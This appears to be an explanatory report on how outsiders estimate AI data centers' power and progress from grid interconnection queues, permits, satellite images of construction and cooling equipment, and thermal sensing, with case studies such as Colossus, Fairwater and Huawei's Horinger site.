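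These documents would be very useful to someone looking for an unusual project, but they go to the utility and ERCOT, and the public gets only totals. ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) combines the figures for utilities that have fewer than five large applicants, to protect customer data. Shareholder-owned utilities sometimes tell their investors a little more. *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection* (Walton, 2026) reports that CenterPoint, which serves Houston, expects its load to grow by 50 percent by the end of 2029. That is still a total for the whole utility, with no names or addresses.

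In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center request in the state. Developers who fail to disclose their ownership, finances and water use could lose access to the grid, according to *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (Patel, 2026). ERCOT then prepared to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*), and Utility Dive gives December 10 as the target date for its findings. The order suggests that the state didn't have a reliable list of who was behind the projects it was planning its grid around. Texas can demand this information because it can refuse to connect the projects, leverage that a foreign government doesn't have.

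### Two queues of similar size

Texas has two interconnection queues, or lists of pending requests to connect to the grid. Vegas counts about 474 GW of requests from large consumers in June 2026, roughly 90 percent of it for data centers. The other queue holds 1,949 proposed power plants and batteries, totaling about 463 GW. The similar totals are a coincidence. The supply couldn't meet the demand even if developers built everything in both queues, because solar farms and batteries make up about 72 percent of the second queue. A solar farm reaches its rated power only in strong sun, and a battery has to be charged before it can supply anything.

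The consumer queue held 38 GW in September 2022, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an independent tracker compiled from ERCOT's slides. It had grown to 63 GW by the end of 2024 and about 226 GW by November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. The June 2026 queue is more than five times ERCOT's record demand of 85.5 GW for all customers combined.

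A sudden increase in the queue is weak evidence that construction is increasing. According to ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026), the queue grew by 178 GW between the end of 2025 and late March, while ERCOT was preparing to change the process. Developers had a good reason to file before the new rules took effect, so an alert set to trigger when the queue grew by half in a quarter would probably have detected a rush to file.

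### Duplicate and speculative requests

A developer who doesn't know which utility can deliver power first may apply to several. If a company wants one 500 MW data center and files a request for it in four places, the queues show 2,000 MW, but the company will build at most 500 MW. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* attributes many of the Texas requests to large cloud companies shopping for sites in this way. Others may come from landowners and small developers who have no customer yet and hope a place in the queue will attract one.

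Deposits only partly discourage this. At $50,000 per megawatt, the deposit for a 1 GW site is $50 million. Epoch AI estimates that such a site typically costs about $30 billion to build and equip, so a serious developer could post deposits in five places for less than 1 percent of the project's cost. The deposit is a bigger obstacle for a speculator with little money.

Disclosure rules may help more. AEP Texas, another large utility, makes applicants reveal any overlapping requests, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. But an applicant could have a duplicate in another state, where a different grid operator keeps the records. The US Department of Energy has asked federal regulators to set standard rules for deposits, readiness and withdrawal (Thomas and Zhao, 2026, *Latest Developments in Large Loads*). Until the rules are uniform, adding up regional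 queues will count some projects more than once.

### What share gets built?

No one has a good completion rate for large consumers yet, because most of the requests are too recent. Data Center Frontier gives the breakdown for April 2026, when applications in Texas totaled 445.8 GW:

- 321 GW had no studies on file with ERCOT.
- 93.7 GW was under ERCOT's review.
- 22 GW had met the planning requirements.
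- 3.2 GW had approval to switch on but wasn't yet operating.
- 5.9 GW was operating.

(The last figure adds up each site's highest use on any date. In March alone, the sites peaked at 3.9 GW.)

lli-radar divides the March figure by the whole queue and gets 0.9 percent "from request to reality". This is far too pessimistic as a completion rate. Henry, in *Large Load Update*, reports that most projects in an earlier and smaller version of the queue were aiming to start by the second quarter of 2028, so they have not had time to succeed or fail.

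A comparison with an older queue is fairer. By April 2026 ERCOT had approved about 9.1 GW to switch on, equal to 24 percent of the 38 GW that was waiting in September 2022. Some of the approved sites surely applied after that date, so the true share of the 2022 queue approved within three and a half years is lower, although more of those projects may still be finished. For power plants, which have a longer record, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that about 14 percent of the capacity that applied to connect to American grids between 2000 and 2018 was running by the end of 2023.

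### From a queue to an expected load

To turn a queue into a forecast, an analyst can sort the requests by how far they have advanced and discount each group separately:

expected load = requested capacity × chance of completion × share of capacity used.

Vegas sorted the Texas requests in late July, when they had reached 498 GW. The chances of completion below are assumptions used only to show how the calculation works.

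| Status of request | Requested | Assumed chance of completion | Expected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing studies suffice | 65 GW | 70% | 45.5 GW |
| ERCOT still deciding whether they suffice | 25 GW | 50% | 12.5 GW |
| Needs a share of the remaining grid capacity | 114 GW | 30% | 34.2 GW |
| No technical model submitted | 20 GW | 5% | 1.0 GW |
| No qualifying study | 274 GW | 5% | 13.7 GW |
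| Total | 498 GW | | 106.9 GW |

For the last factor, *ERCOT Forecasting Large Load Behavior in Operations* (Butler, 2025) reports that Texas data centers approved for 2,805 MW had never used more than 1,397 MW, or roughly half. Multiplying 106.9 GW by one half gives an expected load of about 53 GW, about 11 percent of what developers had requested.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving every chance of completion would lower the expected load to 27 GW. If the chances stayed the same but sites used 80 percent of their capacity, the expected load would be 86 GW, equal to the Texas grid's record peak. The higher usage is quite possible, since some sites in Butler's data may not yet have had all their machines installed.

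ERCOT has the same problem. Its preliminary forecast, based on utility data, had peak demand reaching 367,790 MW in 2032. ERCOT officials say such forecasts are wrong because so many data centers apply prematurely (Cobler, 2026, *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*). In 2025, ERCOT lowered its forecast using the past performance of similar loads and assumed delays of 180 days, S&P Global reported. ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offers two alternative corrections for 2026. One would apply the share of computing sites due by March 2026 that switched on. The other, which ERCOT prefers, would count only the large loads in Batch Zero.

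For someone worried about a particular site, its status matters much more than the total. A project with finished studies and signed contracts deserves attention, while one of the 315 without a qualifying study probably doesn't. However, the public can see only how many projects are in each group, not which ones.

### What permits reveal

Permits are more useful to outsiders because they usually concern a specific address. American developers typically need air, water and building permits, and local governments often post the documents online.

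Even a data center that runs on grid power normally needs an air permit, because its backup diesel generators emit pollutants. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators often buy enough backup power to carry the whole site at its peak, so a permit for fifty 3 MW generators would suggest a peak load of up to 150 MW. Epoch AI warns that this method increasingly fails for the largest AI data centers, some of which have much less backup power than their peak load. An analyst who relied on generator capacity would underestimate the peak load of those sites.

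If a developer wants to burn gas on site, the air permit application often gives more detail, including blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. Other documents add details. A permit for a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, gives the water flow its cooling system can handle, which can be used to calculate how much heat the system can remove. Epoch AI has also used a tax agreement between a developer and a local government.

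Permits can reveal a project years before it opens. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used permit applications and construction progress to forecast that the first phase of Hyperion, a Meta data center in Louisiana, would open in January 2028, more than two years later. But a permit records a plan, which may change. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025. A developer may also exceed a permit, as aerial photographs of the gas turbines at Colossus showed.

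Public access to permits depends heavily on location. Even within the United States, local governments differ in what they publish, and Epoch AI sometimes finds no permits online for a site. English councils post planning applications on their websites, usually with drawings. Chinese law requires officials to publish environmental impact reports for major projects but exempts state and commercial secrets, an exemption the government could presumably use to hide a data center. Without published permits, an analyst may learn nothing about a site until land clearing begins.

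### From bare ground to a running site

The Federation of American Scientists report divides construction into eight steps: site clearing, data hall planning, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, installing cooling equipment and substations, and commissioning, when the operator tests the systems and puts them into service. Nearly all of these are visible from above. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of about ten meters, enough to show cleared land and large buildings. Epoch AI says low-resolution images are available roughly every three days, though clouds can spoil them. Sharper images, which an analyst needs to recognize equipment, are available only sporadically unless someone pays for them.

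Midway through construction, before the roof goes on, the foundations and internal structure of a data center hall are still visible. They may show how many rows of racks the hall will hold, which helps to estimate its eventual capacity.

Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Times for the largest AI sites vary more. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which describes Epoch AI's data, puts the time from the start of construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years. The largest are going from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page.

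A finished roof gives much less warning. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch AI assumes a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, to allow time for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, the researchers wait until it appears. By the time an analyst can see a roofed building with all its cooling units and a finished substation, the computers may already be on.

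Cleared land is a strong sign that something will be built. SynMax, which sells satellite tracking of construction sites, says in *The Megawatt Is the Bottleneck* that it has never seen a data center project cancelled after land clearing. The company has a commercial interest in showing that this sign is reliable, and projects that aren't cancelled can still face long delays or changes of plan. For example, Microsoft paused work in Wisconsin, and OpenAI withdrew from an expansion of its data center in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* cites the Abilene withdrawal as proof that plans can change after construction begins. Cleared land also doesn't show whether the developer intends to build a data center or a warehouse.

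Some data center projects move much faster than average. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends 2025-2027* reviewed 138 projects due to open in 2025. The fastest, a Meta project, apparently went from land clearing on April 27, 2025 to its first structures eight weeks later, on June 22. Meta's other projects were slower than the industry average, so SynMax attributes the speed to the construction method rather than the company.

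xAI built the first Colossus site even faster, turning a closed appliance factory in Memphis into a supercomputer with 100,000 chips in 122 days. The land, foundations, steel and roof were already there, so watching for these stages would have given an analyst no warning. An old factory may also have a substation, like the Foxconn plant in Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI and its partners are building another data center. Someone who wanted to expand quietly would have good reason to look for such buildings.

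### The Ajman data center

Satellite images make it possible to check a company's account of its own progress. In October 2024 Khazna, a large regional data center company, announced that it had broken ground on a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the claim was accurate. Khazna also said the facility would be operating by the third quarter of 2025.

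On April 21, 2025, the company announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from April 3 shows that builders had not finished the foundations and that a large area at the eastern end was bare ground. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that the announcement was wrong.

A very fast crew might have caught up in the 18 days after the April 3 image, so the later pictures are better evidence. In late May and June the builders were still laying what looks like concrete over the foundation layer, and on August 22 the steel was only nearing completion. The report acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It also notes that the company's April update moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, a much more realistic date. Khazna therefore exaggerated its progress at about the same time as it admitted this long delay.

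| Image | What it shows | Time before December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Fenced construction yards and storage units | 31 months |
| October 14, 2024 | Outline of the site, disturbed soil | 26 months |
| April 3, 2025 | Unfinished foundations | 20 months |
| August 22, 2025 | Steel nearing completion | 16 months |
| November 13, 2025 | Roof well advanced | 13 months |

The first image is the earliest sign of the project, but it is recognizable as one only in hindsight. Nobody had announced a data center there in May 2024, and an analyst who saw two construction yards beside a housing development would have had no reason to suspect one. The last row gives a reason to be cautious about Epoch AI's 150-day rule. If the roof was nearly done in November 2025, then under the rule the site would be operating by about spring 2026, well before the date Khazna had set for the first phase.

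### The third substation in Memphis

Substations can give some warning of a site's power supply, because a utility has to build them before it can deliver the power. For example, the Federation of American Scientists report inferred the capacity of the third substation at the first Colossus site from the substation's size.

It was an easy test, though. The utility had announced the substation in May 2025, and the report's annotated satellite image dates from that October, so the estimate matched information that was already public rather than predicting it. The analyst could also compare the substation with one of known capacity right next door, from the same utility and for the same customer. The same comparison could be far off or impossible in another country or where the equipment is indoors, as it often is in China and may be in the hot climate of the Emirates. The report warns against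 expecting exact figures even in Memphis.

### Early signs and reliable signs

Earlier signs are generally less reliable. Permits are probably the best compromise where officials publish them, because they can come more than a year before operation and name a place, an owner and a purpose. Where officials don't publish permits, land clearing is the first sign an outsider can rely on, but only for a new building. Nobody has measured error rates for most of these signs, so the last column of the table is a rough judgment.

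| Sign | Usual warning before operation | How often it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Grid request | Two years or more | Very often. Developers never build most of what they request |
| Company announcement | One to three years | Often, especially about dates |
| Permit | One to two years or more | Sometimes. Developers delay, shrink or enlarge their plans |
| Land clearing | One to 3.6 years | Rarely about whether construction follows, often about what kind |
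| Foundations and steel frame | Several months to 20 months | Rarely, though the purpose may still be unclear |
| Finished roof | About five months, sometimes over a year | Rarely, except about the opening date |
| Cooling equipment and substation | Weeks, or none | Rarely about the type of site, sometimes about its load |

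## How well does cooling equipment reveal a data center's power?

Cooling equipment goes in too late to give much warning of a new data center, but it is one of the best clues to the site's size. Nearly all the power the computers use becomes heat, and the operator has to buy enough equipment to remove it. Epoch AI researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team relies on cooling because they often have little direct information about power.

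### Chillers, cooling towers and dry coolers

Besides chillers and cooling towers, many new sites use dry coolers, which work like a car's radiator. Hot liquid flows through tubes while fans blow outside air over them, and no water evaporates. A dry cooler needs less electricity than a chiller because it has no compressor, but it can't make the liquid colder than the outdoor air.

| Equipment | How it removes heat | What it looks like from above |
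|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | A compressor and refrigerant move heat to coils, and fans cool the coils | A box like a shipping container with a grid of small fans |
| Cooling tower | Some of the warm water evaporates | A rectangular block with a few fans, each several feet across or more |
| Dry cooler | Fans blow air over tubes of hot liquid | A large array of fans, easily mistaken for cooling towers |
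| Water-cooled chiller | A compressor moves heat into water, which goes to a tower or dry cooler | Usually indoors and invisible |

The fans on a cooling tower are easy to count in a good commercial image. The small fans on a chiller are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimeters per pixel, according to the Federation of American Scientists report. Each chiller at the OpenAI data center in Abilene, Texas, has 24 of these fans.

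Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment together with backup generators and a substation, because cooling equipment alone doesn't identify a data center. A warehouse uses too little electricity to need heavy cooling or its own substation. Many factories need both, but few have reason to buy enough generators to keep the whole plant running through a power cut. The generators are narrow boxes in regular rows with no fans on top, so an analyst can tell them from chillers.

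Looking for a substation, cooling equipment and backup generators together also helps rule out bitcoin mines, which Koopmanschap and Barten report can be as large as 500 MW. A mine needs a substation and a lot of cooling, but its owner has little use for backup generators because the machines shut down whenever electricity gets expensive. Chip plants are harder to rule out because they can have all three. A substation next to a data hall may also belong to a neighbor, as the Federation of American Scientists warns in its report.

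### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it takes up. Two formulas then convert cooling capacity into power:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

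The cooling overhead is greater than 1 because it includes heat from sources other than the computing equipment, such as power supplies and lighting. It is less than the peak PUE because the cooling system doesn't have to remove all the heat from the site's electricity use. Outdoor fans, for example, release their heat directly into the air.

Epoch AI's main worked example is a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. Satellite images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives them a total capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower and 15 MW per fan.

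A permit document for the towers gives a total water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry rule of thumb, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one cooling tower ton, a unit of heat removal equal to 4,396 watts. The calculation is then:

144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 watts = about 212 MW

The two results differ by less than 1 percent. This agreement shows that the model can estimate a tower's standard rating from a photograph, but the heat the towers actually remove could be quite different. The permit gives a flow of water, and the heat that water carries also depends on how much it cools in the tower. The rule of thumb assumes a drop of 10°F, or about 5.6°C. The same flow would carry about 152 MW if the water cooled by 4°C and about 305 MW if it cooled by 8°C.

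The next step, from cooling capacity to IT power, is less certain. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google, so the cooling overhead can't be more than 1.2. Even with a correct tower count, the formula then gives at least 175 MW of IT power for the building, more than double the 79 MW that Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives for each of the three finished buildings there. Operators install spare cooling for breakdowns and hot days, which could explain part of the difference, though a cooling capacity of 2.7 times the IT power is high even with spares.

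### How large are the errors?

According to the product specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity can be up to twice the model's prediction or as little as half of it, depending on how the operator runs the unit, including its fan speed. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. The model's predictions were nearly perfect for the two sites where Epoch AI has found the true cooling capacity. For other sites, it compared the predictions with less direct evidence, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips, and they were between 77 and 118 percent of these reference values.

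These figures probably overstate the model's accuracy. Epoch AI says the maximum error was higher at first and that it then tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. A model usually fits data it was tuned on, so its accuracy needs to be tested at new sites. In a further, more cautious analysis, Epoch AI estimates that 80 percent of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimated 300 MW for each of a group of sites, the true figure would be between 214 and 420 MW at about four in five of them.

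Colossus 2 gives a partial check. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated from the cooling equipment that the site could support about 850 MW of IT power in June 2026. The chip clusters listed in SpaceX's securities filing add up to at least 830 MW, but Epoch AI thinks this counts only the AI servers. Adding its usual 14 percent for networking and other equipment gives 946 MW, which would make the cooling estimate about 10 percent too low, still a good result. The two figures are not entirely independent, because the filing described the last 400 MW as the next phase of expansion, and Epoch AI used the cooling count to help decide that this phase was finished.

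For important sites, Epoch AI tries to combine several kinds of evidence. It has six estimates of facility power per building at Abilene, some based on reported power figures and others on the cooling or the chips. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. An analyst with only one of these estimates could have been almost 30 percent above Epoch's figure without being able to tell.

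### The fans in Wisconsin

The largest error Epoch AI reports came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook the large outdoor fans for cooling towers, and the model gave a capacity of 1.5 GW. They recognized this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the fans belonged to a dry cooling system.

Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes a closed loop of water that cools over 90 percent of the site's capacity. Pipes carry hot water to "fins" on each side of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, cool it before it returns. The company fills the loop once and loses no water to evaporation, so the loop lacks the steady water use that can help to reveal a site with cooling towers.

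CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* gives the site's capacity as 337.6 MW, while Glenn Lockwood, who keeps public notes on the site, identifies it with a 450 MW project. Divided among the 172 fans, these figures give roughly 2 to 2.6 MW per fan, compared with 15 MW for each of the slightly smaller fans at Omaha. The comparison is rough, but the gap exists because a dry cooler only warms the air passing through it, while a cooling tower also adds water vapor, which holds a great deal of heat.

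The mistake made the estimate three to four times the site's actual power, well beyond the factor of two that the specifications allow for. Epoch AI noticed because the result was absurd, but the estimate might have gone into the database if the mistake had only doubled it.

Amazon's standard data center buildings have no obvious fans outside and are hard to analyze from directly above, so Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them. An analyst has to estimate their power some other way, for example from permits. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly.

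### Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia

Cooling equipment is most useful for estimating a data center's power where few permits are public and substations are often indoors, as in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use it to estimate the power of one of the country's largest AI data centers. The site is in a development zone in Inner Mongolia where satellite images show that whole villages were demolished to make room for data centers.

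Huawei's campus has North, South and West zones with nearly identical three-story buildings. In the South and West zones, cooling towers and chillers crowd the roofs. In the published image, one North zone building has three towers and a few small chillers, and another has no visible cooling equipment. The equipment hadn't changed for at least six months, so the sparse roofs weren't unfinished. Cottier and Bye conclude that the North zone is unlikely to hold powerful AI chips, because modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times the industry's average power in the same space. An estimate based on floor area would have counted all three zones.

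That left four buildings with dense cooling, two in each of the other zones. Their combined IT power capacity is 286 MW according to the model.

The images also contain clues about which buildings are running. The fans on some cooling towers have colored "ghosts" around them. A satellite camera typically records each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan blade appears in a different place in each color. A cloud of condensed water vapor above a tower is another clue.

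Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses these signs to judge whether a building is operating. In February 2025, Building 4 in the South zone was structurally complete except for several cooling towers. By March 2026 it had more towers, but a crane still stood over it and no vapor was visible. Vapor was visible above Building 1 in the West zone on the same date, so the weather was probably suitable for seeing it. The researchers decided that Building 4 wasn't yet running at full capacity. In May 2026 they saw colored ghosts on its fans and cars parked in front, and marked it as operational, 15 months after it had first looked nearly finished.

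Moving fans are good evidence that a cooling system is on, but they don't show how hard the computers are working. Fans also turn while engineers are testing a new building. The absence of vapor is weaker evidence that the system is off, because vapor depends on the weather and the type of equipment, and dry coolers never produce any.

By August 2026, three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. Epoch AI estimates their IT power at 170 MW and expects 216 MW once the fourth opens, which it estimates will happen in late December. These totals are lower than the cooling capacity because Epoch AI multiplies by 76 percent, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger development zone. If Huawei uses a larger share of its racks than its neighbors do, the estimates are too low.

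Estimating computing capacity from power is even less certain. Cottier and Bye couldn't see the chips, so they inferred the types from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

The amount of computing a data center can do with a given amount of power depends heavily on the type of chip. Horinger uses about 2,100 watts of IT power per H100-equivalent, roughly two and a half times as much as Colossus 2. An analyst who measured Horinger's 170 MW correctly but assumed its chips were as efficient as those in Colossus 2 would estimate about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

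Epoch AI produced a detailed estimate for the Horinger site in China from outside, but nobody has published a meter reading or chip count to check it against. The site was also not hidden. Land clearing began after an official ceremony, and Epoch AI also used Huawei documents and a local government notice about the fourth building.

### The dispute over satellite images

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the computing power behind AI, argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking its spread because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are difficult to work out from above. The 2026 Federation of American Scientists report counters that images can independently confirm construction and visible equipment, and support broad estimates of capacity. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's data center project and so had some stake in the method.

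The two sides disagree less than this suggests. The report concedes that images can't show chips or other indoor hardware, and it calls the cooling figures approximations of capacity rather than measurements of energy use. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a broad estimate of capacity is useful. The report's main example is not very persuasive. It says Epoch AI's calculations for the first Colossus site ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, consistent with a published capacity of 300 MW, but a range that wide would have been consistent with many other capacities too.

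In January 2026, Elon Musk was claiming that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI had found only about 350 MW of cooling there. Even if Epoch AI's model had underestimated the cooling by a factor of two, its full margin of error, the equipment could have handled only 700 MW. Based on SpaceX's filing, Epoch AI now thinks the site had 239 MW of IT power at the time. The cooling estimate was precise enough to refute the 1 GW claim, but not to determine whether the site was running at 240 or 350 MW.

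Heim and Pilz's doubts matter more when the owner wants to hide something. Musk had no reason to hide the chillers at Colossus 2, and Huawei left its cooling towers in plain view. Scher and Thiergart accept that cooling equipment might distinguish AI data centers from other kinds, but expect that a government could disguise the difference fairly easily. For example, some H100 servers use air cooling. An operator could also spread AI chips thinly through ordinary data halls, so that no building needed much more rooftop cooling than those in Horinger's North zone. This would take more space and cabling, but a government breaking a treaty might gladly accept that.

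### What capacity leaves out

Even a perfect estimate of cooling capacity mainly gives an upper limit on the heat a site can release. The load may be far lower because the operator has installed spare units, hasn't filled the racks or has left chips idle, and counting fans doesn't reveal any of this. In January, the cooling capacity at Colossus 2 was nearly 50 percent higher than Epoch AI's current figure for its IT power that month, because the operator was adding cooling ahead of the next chips.

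Capacity is also a poor guide to how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI assigns 79 MW of IT power to each of the three finished buildings at Omaha. But it estimates that the first has 40,000 H100-equivalents, the second 48,000 and the third 111,000, because Google's chips improved between 2024 and 2026. These computing estimates are based on assumptions about which chips Google was installing at the time. If Google replaced the chips in the first building with newer ones that used the same total power, the building's computing capacity could nearly triple without any new cooling equipment outside.

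A data center's user and purpose are even harder to infer. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another large site in Inner Mongolia has 221 MW of IT power, but says only that its chips may belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The evidence that Huawei designed the servers at Horinger for training and running large AI models comes from the company's documents.

A site's computing capacity can also go to a new user without any visible sign. In May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all the computing capacity of the first Colossus site, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* notes no major changes at the site between February and a mid-June image, apart from some solar panels beside the building.

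## Can satellites see the waste heat?

An outsider could try to use a thermal sensor on a satellite to measure how much heat a site is releasing, rather than how much its cooling equipment could remove. Such sensors easily detect gas flares, and the sharpest ones can probably show whether a chiller is running. Estimating heat output in megawatts from a thermal image is much harder.

### From radiation to temperature

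Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and a warmer surface gives off more:

radiated power per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × T⁴

T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Emissivity is a number between 0 and 1 that compares the material with a perfect radiator. With an emissivity of 1, a surface at 27°C radiates 459 watts per square meter, and one at 37°C radiates 524.

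A thermal sensor measures radiation in one or more wavelength bands. Software converts the measurement to a brightness temperature, which is the temperature at which a perfect radiator would emit the same amount. Correcting this for the surface material and the air between the surface and the sensor gives the land surface temperature, which is the temperature of the ground, roofs and plants. It can be very different from the air temperature.

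The correction for material can be very inaccurate on an industrial roof. Asphalt has an emissivity of about 0.95, and assuming a value of 1 would make a 27°C surface appear nearly 4°C too cold. Bare metal often has an emissivity below 0.3 and mostly reflects the sky, which is much colder than the ground, so a hot metal duct can look cold.

During the day, sunlight can heat a dark roof to 60°C or more, which is hotter than most cooling equipment. A sensor that works at wavelengths of 3 to 5 micrometers also picks up reflected sunlight. Night images avoid both problems, although asphalt and concrete stay warm for hours after sunset. Clouds block thermal infrared day and night, and on average they cover more than half of the Earth's land.

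Pixel size matters most for a data center, because the sensor averages everything inside a pixel. A chiller that covers 36 square meters and is 15°C warmer than the roof around it would raise the average of a pixel 100 meters across by only 0.05°C. Fifty such chillers in the same pixel would raise it by 2.7°C. A good sensor can detect that, but a patch of darker roofing could cause the same rise. If the pixels are 3.5 meters across, a single chiller fills about three of them and stands out.

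### The sensors in orbit

| Sensor | Pixel size | How often it can look | Thermal wavelengths (micrometers) | Pixels on a 20-hectare site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotSat (SatVu) | 3.5 m | Every one to two days, if pointed there | About 3 to 5 | About 16,000 |
| ECOSTRESS (NASA, on the space station) | About 70 m | Every few days, at varying hours | About 8 to 12.5 | About 40 |
| Landsat 8 and 9 (NASA and US Geological Survey) | 100 m | Every 8 days, usually mid-morning | About 10.6 to 12.5 | 20 |
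| VIIRS (NASA and NOAA) | 375 or 750 m | At least twice a day | About 3.7 to 12 | One or fewer |

HotSat-1, the first satellite from the British company SatVu, reached orbit in June 2023 and failed that December, according to the European Space Agency's *HotSat-1 Overview*. HotSat-2 followed on March 30, 2026, and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) lists it as operational in its *Satellite* entry. It began commercial service in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). WMO's *Space-based Capabilities (OSCAR/Space)* gives October 1 as HotSat-3's launch date. If HotSat-3 takes three months to enter commercial service, as HotSat-2 did, it would be ready around New Year. As of early December 2026, HotSat-2 is the only one of the three clearly in service.

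The revisit time of one to two days in ESA's *New Announcement of Opportunity offers thermal infrared imaging from HotSat-1* (2024) applies to a place the operator has chosen. Each image covers about 16 square kilometers. The HotSat-1 archive in ESA's *Announcement of Opportunity for HotSat-1* has 438 images, which together cover at most 0.005 percent of the Earth's land. Landsat covers nearly all land every eight days but can't make out a chiller. An analyst would therefore have to find a suspicious site some other way before asking SatVu for an image.

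The standard HotSat-1 product is also a picture, not a temperature map. ESA offers a prototype brightness temperature version on request, but only for selected scenes. The sensor's sensitivity is 2°C, so it could miss equipment only slightly warmer than its surroundings.

### Spreading out 100 MW

A data center that draws 100 MW and covers 20 hectares (200,000 square meters) releases 500 watts of heat per square meter of land, about half the power of direct midday sunshine. Farther out, the same heat is spread over a much larger area. The estimated warming is the heat per square meter divided by the rate at which a surface loses heat as it warms. Outdoors in a light breeze, a surface loses at least 10 to 15 watts per square meter for each degree it warms. The table uses 12.5 and assumes, very unrealistically, that all the heat goes into the ground and roofs.

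| Area | Size | Heat per square meter | Warming if surfaces absorbed it all |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site itself | 0.2 km² | 500 W | 40°C |
| Circle of 1.6 km radius | 8 km² | 12.5 W | 1°C |
| Circle of 4.5 km radius | 64 km² | 1.6 W | 0.13°C |
| Circle of 10 km radius | 314 km² | 0.3 W | 0.03°C |

The real warming is far smaller because cooling systems are designed to put the heat into the air. If the air leaves the fans 10°C warmer than it went in, carrying off 100 MW takes about 10 tonnes of air a second. The warm air rises, mixes and blows away. A satellite can hardly detect it because engineers choose wavelengths that pass through air almost unabsorbed, so that the sensor can observe the ground.

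Satellites can therefore see only the surfaces the air has passed over. Suppose the site has two hectares of coils, fans and housings, all 15°C warmer than their surroundings. The extra warmth makes them radiate about 2 MW more, and the other 98 MW leaves with the air. Cooling towers are even harder to see because their vapor releases its heat only when it condenses, often far from the site. On a summer afternoon, a working tower can be cooler than the roof it stands on.

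Surface temperature is also a poor guide to load. Two chillers may both be at 40°C while one moves twice as much air and so removes about twice as much heat. An analyst would need the air flow, outdoor temperature and wind at that moment to calculate megawatts from an image. A thermal image is better for showing whether equipment is on.

### Flares, kilns and furnaces

Very hot sources are far easier to detect. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of temperature, so a gas flare at about 1,750 kelvins radiates over 1,100 times as much per square meter as ground at 27°C. The contrast is even greater at short wavelengths, where cool objects emit almost nothing. At 1.6 micrometers, the flare is about 50 billion times brighter than the same area of ground, so one square meter of flame would emit about 90,000 times as much at that wavelength as all the ground in a 750-meter pixel.

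VIIRS Nightfire, which Christopher Elvidge and colleagues developed, uses this contrast. At night there is no reflected sunlight, so a bright pixel at 1.6 micrometers almost certainly contains something burning or glowing. The software fits the pixel's brightness at several wavelengths to the curve that a hot object would produce. The shape of the curve gives the temperature, and its height gives the size of the source. Flares are usually hotter than wildfires and stay in the same place night after night. The Nightfire survey for 2012 found 7,467 flares worldwide, even though its pixels were far too coarse to show the equipment.

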